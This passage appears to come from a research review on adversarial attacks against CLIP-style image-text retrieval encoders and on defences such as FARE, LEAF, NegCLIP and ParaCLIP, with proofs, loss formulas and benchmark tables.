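A cleaner test uses simple scenes in which both captions make equal sense, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP chose the right caption barely more often than chance. They then trained linear classifiers to predict a named object's colour from a single image or text embedding. On new combinations of colour and object, the classifiers were 96% accurate for images and 100% for texts.

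The paper compares these figures with 12% for guessing among eight colours. A fairer baseline is about 50%, because an encoding that captured which two colours were present, but not which object had which, would allow a correct guess half the time. The results are still far above that. Accuracy for images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

CLIP's embeddings therefore contain much of the information about which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing an image with a text doesn't use it properly. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix $A$ to transform the text embeddings, and left both encoders unchanged:

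$$\text{score} = f(x)\cdot A\,g(t)$$

When the training included captions with swapped attributes, which random batches lack, accuracy on new scenes rose from 58% to 95%. This is the best evidence for the first explanation, though that explanation needs one correction. Ordinary contrastive training does let each encoder learn which attribute goes with which object, but it does little to make the image and text encoders represent these pairings in the same way.

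The explanation doesn't directly cover the most common caption attack, which replaces a word. "Gun" and "umbrella" are different words, so even a bag-of-words encoder could detect the change. The argument about the loss can be extended to this case. If "woman" and "tram" are enough to pick out the right caption from the batch, giving "umbrella" more weight would do little to reduce the loss. This inference would explain why some nouns have so little influence on the embedding, but the experiments above didn't test it.

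The theory predicts that newer embedders trained with hard negatives, such as Gemini Embedding 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, will make fewer word-order errors only if those negatives include rearranged captions.

### The modality gap and unstable rankings

The second explanation is based on the gap between image and text embeddings. This gap also helps explain why one noisy image can rank first for thousands of captions. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that a wider gap makes rankings less stable under certain conditions.

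One theory is that the gap between image and text embeddings begins at the start of training, when an encoder places all images in one tight cluster and all texts in another. Training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. After that, the loss hardly pushes the clusters together, because an image only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

For the theorem, take an image embedding $y$ and two stored captions $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $x_1$ closer to the image. Measure all positions from the midpoint of the two captions, and let $g$ be the vector from the average text to the average image. There are two main assumptions:

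- The gap $g$ is perpendicular to the differences between items of the same kind.
- Random noise changes the stored captions equally in every direction, without moving their midpoint.

The proof then has four steps:

1. Let $w = x_1 - x_2$. The search prefers $x_1$ as long as $w\cdot y > 0$.
2. Noise changes $w$ to $w+\eta$, so $x_1$ stays first if $w\cdot y > -\eta\cdot y$.
3. The random term $\eta\cdot y$ has variance $s^2\lVert y\rVert^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of each coordinate of $\eta$.
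4. Now close the gap by replacing $y$ with $y-g$. The margin $w\cdot y$ stays the same because $g$ is perpendicular to $w$. By Pythagoras, $\lVert y-g\rVert^2 = \lVert y\rVert^2-\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the variance falls.

Suppose the margin is 0.01, $s$ is 0.01, the image is at distance 1 from the midpoint, and the gap has length 0.8. With normally distributed noise, $x_1$ stays first 84% of the time. Closing the gap reduces the distance to 0.6 and raises this percentage to 95%.

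In real encoders the gap isn't exactly perpendicular, so the proposed correction first removes the part that isn't:

$$g' = g - VV^{\top}g$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions in which the stored items vary. The operator then moves every stored item by $g'$ towards the average query. All items move equally, so the ranking for any query stays the same when there is no noise. In tests on several pretrained models, this made results more stable under random noise and under rounding of the embeddings, without lowering accuracy.

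### What closing the gap can and can't fix

The correction removes only the effect of noise along the gap in the stored items. It can't help when someone changes the query. Chowers and colleagues prove that the shift preserves the nearest item for every query, including a reworded query or an image with added noise. Tran and Rossetto suggest that the gap is one reason tiny edits to a query reorder the results, but this theorem doesn't support that.

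The test on rephrased text used multiple-choice questions about pictures. The researchers joined each question to each of its possible answers, embedded the resulting texts and chose the one closest to the picture. To simulate rephrasing, they replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer and drew three wrong answers at random. Closing the gap raised accuracy on these altered questions.

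They acknowledge that rephrasing breaks their assumptions, because it shifts many texts in the same direction and mostly within the space that texts already occupy. If the shift stayed entirely within that space, it would have no effect, so the improvement must come from the part of the shift outside that space or from something else in the test. Swapping one accepted answer for another is also a poor model of how people reword a search.

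The correction may be more useful against planted images. A hub image already sits part of the way across the gap between images and captions. If the operator shifts every stored image across that gap and ranks by distance, the hub could overshoot and lose its advantage. This is a guess, because the researchers tested random noise, not attacks. An attacker who knew about the shift could also allow for it. The correction would not change rankings based on plain dot product, because the shift adds the same amount to every image's score.

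### Can one cosine space represent everything?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that some errors are built into the geometry of CLIP. They say that an ideal space of unit vectors would have to meet four conditions:

1. Images match the objects they contain better than absent ones, and pictures of the same object stay close together.
2. A red car with a black ball gets a different embedding from a black car with a red ball.
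3. Different positions and spatial relations get different embeddings, and pictures that share an arrangement are closer than pictures that don't.
4. "Not a chair" is less similar to "chair" than to any other text, and "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more alike than "chair" and "penguin".

According to the abstract, no space can satisfy any two of these conditions together. The proofs are meant to show only that the first condition conflicts with each of the others.

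For attributes, the argument starts by placing a picture of two objects at the point that best matches both and avoids all the rest. That point is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length 1. The embedding of an object $x$ with attribute $a$ is then

$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$$

where $i$ and $t$ are image and text embeddings, $\delta$ is small and $p$ sets the weight of the attribute. Adding a second object $y$ with attribute $b$ gives a vector in the direction of

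$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$$

where $q$ is the weight of the second attribute. Swapping the attributes leaves this sum unchanged, so the two scenes have the same embedding.

The proof's first step is weak because it requires the best possible placement, while the condition only requires present objects to score higher than absent ones. A small departure from that placement leaves room for the missing information. If one scene and its caption have a component of +0.1 along a new direction, perpendicular to the rest, and the other scene and its caption have −0.1, the right caption scores 0.02 higher than the swapped one, while the objects' scores fall by about half a percent. With CLIP's multiplier at 100, a lead of 0.02 favours the right caption by about 7 to 1.

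The argument about negation has a similar gap. It places the embedding of "not a chair" exactly opposite that of "chair", so two negated texts are only as similar as the same texts without the negation. Adding a small shared component to the embeddings of all negated texts would make them more similar and still satisfy the rest of the condition.

The proof's assumptions don't fit real encoders well either. It assumes that the embeddings of all objects sum to zero, but CLIP-style models keep each kind of embedding in a limited region, so their average is well away from zero. Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers could tell the two colour arrangements apart, so the arrangements can't have had the same embedding. Their matrix also recovered most of the information while still comparing one vector per image with one per text.

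Kang and colleagues show that existing encoders perform badly. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 30.5% on a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%. Their alternative keeps a separate vector for each image patch and text token, and trains a small network on the table of similarities between patches and tokens. It scored 62.6% after training on artificial scenes, while CLIP fine-tuned on the same data scored 25.5%.

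This fits the theory, but one short training run can't rule out that other training would work. Part of the gain came from fixed codes that the researchers assigned to words such as "above". Without them, the score was 48.6%.

A single vector must still have some limit on how much detail it can hold, especially in crowded scenes, but the evidence doesn't show that ordinary captions exceed that limit. The theory applies equally to Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Gemini Embedding 2, which also compare single vectors by cosine similarity. If either model scored high on all four abilities, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

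### Fixing one error can worsen another

Jacobsen and colleagues described two errors, excess sensitivity to harmless changes and excess invariance to important ones. As a fourth explanation, Tramèr and colleagues argue that both result from measuring the size of a change by something other than its meaning.

Suppose a distance measure ranks a harmless edit as larger than one that changes the meaning. A model trained to ignore only changes smaller than the meaningful edit may still react to the harmless one, while a model trained to ignore changes up to the size of the harmless edit will miss the meaningful one. The only complete solution is a measure that always ranks harmless edits as smaller, but building one is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify every input by finding the nearest labelled example.

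The direct evidence comes from altered handwritten digits. When changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range led people to read a different digit, an ordinary classifier matched their new reading in 33% of cases, while one trained to resist noise of that size never did. This comparison uses a few dozen pictures at most, but classifiers did progressively worse as they were trained against more noise. Rotating and shifting the digits during training reduced the problem without removing it.

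It is less clear whether noise training has the same effect on retrieval encoders, because the digit experiments measured a classifier's final answers, whereas a search compares embeddings. Tramèr and colleagues cite other work that found the opposite effect inside noise-trained classifiers, where inputs with different meanings were less likely to have nearly identical internal representations.

The trade-off should be harder to avoid for text than for faint pixel noise. An encoder could in principle ignore every pixel change of 2/255 and lose almost no useful information, but one trained to ignore every one-word change would have to treat "brown grass" and "blue grass" alike. Training against false captions can cause the reverse error, where the encoder treats captions with the same meaning as different, as it did with "chestnut grass". Avoiding both errors requires training examples of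 edits that change the meaning and edits that preserve it, classified by meaning rather than by the number of words changed.

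## Experiments that retrain encoders to resist

Retraining an encoder to resist one kind of attack also tests whether different attacks exploit the same weakness. So far, training against pixel noise hasn't helped against misleading words, or vice versa, which suggests that they exploit different weaknesses. Retrained encoders mostly resist the kind of edit used in their training, and some get worse at other things, such as recognising a harmless rewording.

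The experiments below all retrain versions of CLIP or BLIP, or older models. The results may not apply to embedders built on multimodal language models, such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

### Training on the worst noise

Adversarial fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on attacked examples. In each round, the program searches for the most damaging change to the input within a set limit, then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the damage.

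TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for CLIP's image encoder $f$, using labelled pictures. Let $t_j$ be the sentence "a photo of a" followed by the $j$-th label, and let $y_i$ be the right label for picture $x_i$. With the text encoder $g$ fixed, TeCoA solves

$$\min_{f}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i}\left(-\log\frac{e^{f(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot g(t_{y_i})}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot g(t_j)}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_p |\delta_{i,p}|\le\epsilon$$

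The attacker chooses the noise $\delta_i$ to lower the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and training raises that probability again. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, TeCoA greatly improves resistance to noise but generalises poorly to classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data.

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $f_0$, and trains the new one to give a noisy picture the embedding that the clean picture used to have:

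$$\min_{f}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i}\lVert f(x_i+\delta_i)-f_0(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The noise has the same limit as in TeCoA. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, an operator can put the hardened encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

### A two-step search for damaging typos

LEAF, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, applies the same idea to the text encoder. Its name stands for Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning. If $g_0$ is the original text encoder and $t'$ is a version of caption $t_i$ with at most $k$ character edits, the training solves

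$$\min_{g}\sum_i \max_{t'}\lVert g(t')-g_0(t_i)\rVert^2$$

Finding the worst $t'$ means trying actual edits, and the program has to do this for every caption in every round. LEAF saves time by searching in two steps. For "a dog on a beach", they might go like this:

1. Pick 50 positions at random, counting the gaps between characters. Put a space at each one in turn, which gives captions such as "a d g on a beach". Keep the position where the space moves the embedding furthest.
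2. Try 50 random characters at that position, such as "a d#g on a beach", and keep the most damaging.

LEAF therefore tries 100 captions for each character it changes, however long the caption is. Charmer, an earlier attack by members of the same team, tries every position and then tests the whole alphabet at the most promising ones. Its stronger version took 118 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, while LEAF took 3.2 seconds. Accuracy under attack was almost the same after training with either method, at 60.2% for Charmer and 59.8% for LEAF.

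### When a typo makes a new word

LEAF normally rejects edits that create a different English word, such as "beer" for "bear", because an encoder that learns to ignore these edits also learns to ignore real differences in meaning. The researchers also trained encoders without this rule.

The table shows results for CLIP ViT-L/14, with a FARE image encoder in every row. The ImageNet column gives accuracy at matching unaltered pictures to class names. The AG-News column gives accuracy at sorting news items into four categories after an attacker has changed one character.

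| Edits used to train the text encoder | ImageNet, no attack | AG-News, one character changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 44.5% |
| One character, no new words | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| One character, new words allowed | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Two characters, no new words | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Two characters, new words allowed | 53.3% | 67.8% |

With two-character edits, allowing new words gained about four points under attack but lost 17 on ordinary pictures. The embeddings of different class names also moved closer together as the training attack grew stronger, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. This resembles the trade-off Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

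LEAF can get much of its benefit without finding the worst typo. Training on a single random edit per caption, with no new words introduced, raised AG-News accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 54.4%, more than half of the improvement from the full search.

### Hardening one encoder leaves the other exposed

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared all four combinations of plain and hardened encoders on ViT-L/14:

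| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, noise up to 2/255 | AG-News, no attack | AG-News, one character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Hardened | Plain | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Plain | Hardened | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Hardened | Hardened | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Only the model with both encoders hardened resists both kinds of attack. The image and text scores come from different tasks, so they don't show whether the model withstands typos better than noise.

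This outcome was almost guaranteed because the researchers trained each encoder separately. Hardening the text encoder left the image encoder unchanged, so the same noise moved its embeddings just as far. Hardening one encoder could have compensated for the other's errors only by spreading the categories farther apart, and it did not spread them far enough.

Retraining encoders to resist noise also makes them less accurate on unaltered pictures, and the loss varies by dataset. Across 13 other image datasets, retraining both encoders lowered ViT-L/14's average accuracy from 71.6% to 66.3%. On one set of satellite images, it fell from 63.4% to 28.7%.

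### Typos in a COCO search

The team also tested text-to-image retrieval with 1,000 COCO captions as queries. The attacker changed one or two characters in each query to move it towards an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The table gives Recall@1, averaged over three such sentences.

| Model | Encoders | No attack | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
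| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Plain | 49.11% | 37.31% | 30.66% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Hardened | 48.71% | 45.06% | 40.22% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Plain | 58.64% | 47.81% | 39.26% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Hardened | 56.80% | 52.97% | 49.31% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Plain | 60.64% | 47.93% | 37.51% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Hardened | 55.98% | 52.30% | 48.71% |

When queries contained two wrong characters, the plain ViT-L/14 lost 38% of its correct answers and the hardened one lost 17%. Hardening barely lowered ViT-L/14's score on clean queries, but it lowered ViT-g/14's by nearly five points.

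These gains may not extend to other changes in wording. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test word-level edits, because such edits often change the meaning, or attacks that alter the image and the text together. Tran and Rossetto add that the symbols and digits used in this kind of training are unlike what people normally type, but the hardened model was one of the two least brittle in their tests.

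*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) comes closer to testing combined attacks. Its training method, MMCoA, protected COCO retrieval against Co-Attack better than TeCoA did. But the word Co-Attack substitutes into a caption often makes the caption false. An encoder that still ranks the original picture first may have resisted the attack or failed to detect the change.

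### Training on false captions

To resist false captions, an encoder has to become more sensitive to small changes in the text, whereas LEAF trains it to be less sensitive. The usual way to increase sensitivity is to train on hard negatives.

Shi and colleagues did this in 2018 with the altered captions they had used to attack VSE++. For an image $i$ with true caption $c$, they added a term to the training loss:

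$$\max_{c''}\big[\alpha+s(i,c'')-s(i,c)\big]_{+}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $c''$ is a false version of the caption, and $[\cdot]_{+}$ replaces negative values with zero. The term is zero once the true caption's score exceeds that of every false one by at least the margin $\alpha$. Each time, the program drew eight false versions at random from about 1,000 for each caption.

When all three kinds of false caption were added to the gallery, Recall@1 fell from 50.2% to 47.4% for the retrained model, VSE-C, and from 55.7% to 35.6% for VSE++. VSE-C was therefore much more robust to the false captions, but less accurate in an ordinary search.

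Shi and colleagues also trained models on one kind of change at a time, which shows how far resistance to one kind extends to others. The table shows how many Recall@1 points each model lost.

| Training | Nouns changed | Numerals changed | Relations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (VSE++) | 10.0 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Nouns | 1.5 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Numerals | 2.3 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Relations | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
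| All three | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Training on altered nouns did little for altered numerals or relations, but training on altered numerals helped with all three. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because changing "a cat" to "five cats" also changes the noun's form. The model did learn something about counting, since it also did better than VSE++ when one plural number replaced another, but nearly all the plural numbers in those captions were between two and five.

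The same rules produced the training and test captions, which makes the method look more effective than it is. Wu and colleagues later attacked VSE-C by changing attributes, a type of change it hadn't been trained on. It lost 44% of its correct answers, compared with 66% for VSE++, so some of the resistance carried over.

Park and colleagues used rougher negatives to retrain BLIP. They selected each word of a caption with a probability of 30%, then either deleted it or replaced it with a random word. If $\tilde{c}$ is the corrupted caption and $x$ the image, their semantic contrastive loss is

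$$L_{SC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(g(\tilde{c}),f(x))+\cos(g(\tilde{c}),g(c))\big]$$

Training lowers the corrupted caption's similarity to both the image and the true caption. Together with a similar loss for altered images, this raised BLIP's Recall@1 on RoCOCO's random-word captions from 48.4% to 68.2%. Park and colleagues say the gain was this large because the training and the test took their random words from the same vocabulary.

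The loss also penalizes some captions that are still true. Deleting "red" from "a woman with a red umbrella" leaves an accurate description, but training still pushes its embedding away from the image's. This could make the model too sensitive to harmless edits.

### NegCLIP against a writer that adapts

NegCLIP, trained on captions with swapped words, did much better than CLIP on the ARO relation test. But MAC's caption writer fooled NegCLIP in 40.81% of cases, almost as often as it fooled CLIP (42.10%). The results of Ahn and colleagues also imply that, before retraining, the writer fooled NegCLIP slightly more often than CLIP (about 20.7% against 19.2%).

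NegCLIP started from a smaller CLIP than the one in this comparison, so a fair test would attack both NegCLIP and that smaller model. Even if the training gave some protection, NegCLIP was still vulnerable in two cases out of five.

Training on hard negatives can also make a model overreact to harmless edits. Kamath and colleagues found that models overreacted most to harmless edits that resembled the harmful ones in their training. NegCLIP, for example, was among the models that overreacted most to swaps that kept the meaning, such as changing "a cat and a dog" to "a dog and a cat". Models trained on replaced words overreacted to harmless replacements, and also handled harmless swaps worse than the original CLIP. Training on hard negatives also lowered the scores of the original true captions.

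### When hard negatives damage ordinary search

*A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious damage. The experiment retrained BLIP's text encoder on captions for 500,000 images and kept the image encoder fixed. Qwen2-VL generated extra true captions and plausible false ones. The table shows Recall@1 for finding the right text for an image. Flickr30K and COCO have short captions, while ShareGPT4V and DOCCI have long descriptions.

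| Training | Flickr30K | COCO | ShareGPT4V | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLIP | 55.2% | 41.0% | 42.8% | 49.5% |
| Two true captions per image | 54.5% | 36.3% | 36.5% | 33.7% |
| Two true captions and one false one | 50.8% | 32.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% |

Adding the false caption lowered scores by about four points on short captions and 11 or 12 on long descriptions. The average cosine similarity between long descriptions and their images fell from 0.49 in the original BLIP to about 0.37 after this training, while the similarity for short captions hardly changed. Training on short true captions alone lowered the long-description similarity on DOCCI to between 0.42 and 0.47, so the false captions caused only part of the drop.

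Ghazanfari and colleagues report that, in a separate test, one false caption per image cut Recall@1 on Flickr30K from 52.1% to 25.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the 50.8% in the table, unless the mix of true captions makes a large difference.

They suggest that the fixed image encoder is the cause, because the text encoder learns to separate "red car" from "blue car" but the image embeddings can't change to support the distinction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix greatly improved CLIP's matching of colours to objects without changing the image encoder, although only in very simple scenes.

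The BLIP experiment measured how much this training harmed ordinary retrieval, but did not test whether the model got better at rejecting false captions. The harm may be smaller when both encoders can adapt. But anyone who trains on false captions, or on negated ones as in *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), should test retrieval with long descriptions as well as short captions.

Long captions remain a weak point even for models designed to handle them. *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP for long text. The resulting model scored the true caption above a subtly altered one in 62.07% of cases, compared with 54.01% for the older Long-CLIP and 50% for guessing.

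### Training on paraphrases

Training an encoder on paraphrases should make its results more consistent when people reword a search, but it might also teach the encoder to ignore changes in wording that matter. In *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found no sign that their model, ParaCLIP, ignored such changes.

They used language models to rewrite five million web captions in two steps. The first rewrite turned a messy caption $c$ into plain language, $p_1$. The second reworded that version again, $p_2$, for example by changing "reversible" to "can be flipped over". With the image encoder fixed, they trained the text encoder on the sum of three contrastive losses:

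$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_1(x,p_2)+\mathcal{L}_2(c,p_1)+\mathcal{L}_3(p_1,p_2)$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ matches images with texts, and the other two match texts with their rewrites. The next table shows the effect on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. The overlap column compares the first ten results for a query and its paraphrase. The next two columns show how often the model ranked a true caption above one with swapped relations or attributes. Random guessing would give 50%.

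| Training | Overlap | Relations | Attributes | Recall@5, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 59.7% | 63.2% | 54.8% |
| Original web captions | 68.9% | 58.0% | 62.4% | 58.0% |
| Only the two text losses | 70.5% | 61.5% | 65.1% | 51.8% |
| All three losses (ParaCLIP) | 72.2% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 58.8% |

ParaCLIP's results changed less when the text was reworded, and it became slightly better at detecting changes in meaning. Training on the original captions raised overlap by 1.7 points, so about a third of ParaCLIP's gain came from extra training alone.

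The difference in losses probably explains why training on paraphrases didn't make the encoder less sensitive to changes in meaning. LEAF only pulls an edited caption's embedding towards the original's, whereas a contrastive loss also pushes captions with different meanings apart. Random captions rarely differ only by a swapped relation, so the contrastive loss does little to teach the encoder word order, and 60.7% is still a poor score.

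A model can also tolerate rewording well but be poor at detecting changes in meaning. A version of OpenCLIP that began with a pretrained language model as its text encoder had an overlap of 72.5% before any paraphrase training, but scored only 35.6% on relations. ParaCLIP's training raised these figures to 74.5% and 43.2%. The resulting model was the most consistent under paraphrase, but still did worse than guessing on swapped relations.

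### Which defences faced an adaptive attacker

NegCLIP's measured resistance depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt to it. Captions selected with CLIP fooled NegCLIP in only 25.40% of cases, so a test using only those captions would have made it look far more resistant than CLIP.

| Defence | Attack on the retrained model | Could the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| FARE and LEAF | Noise and character edits computed on the hardened model | Yes, but only with those kinds of edit |
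| NegCLIP | Captions selected on NegCLIP by a retrained writer | Yes |
| VSE-C | Captions made by the same rules as in training | No |
| BLIP with semantic contrastive loss | RoCOCO's fixed captions | No |
| ParaCLIP | Ordinary paraphrases | No |

Dyslexify, the defence against words written in images, hasn't faced an adaptive attacker either.

FARE and LEAF kept a large part of their gains when the attacker could adapt. On AG-News, the attacker could even create new words, which LEAF's training had not allowed. This may be partly because both methods search for new attacks on the current encoder in every round of training. Shi and colleagues' rules and NegCLIP's word swaps produce the same kinds of false caption throughout training, so an attacker that learns to write captions can look for other kinds.
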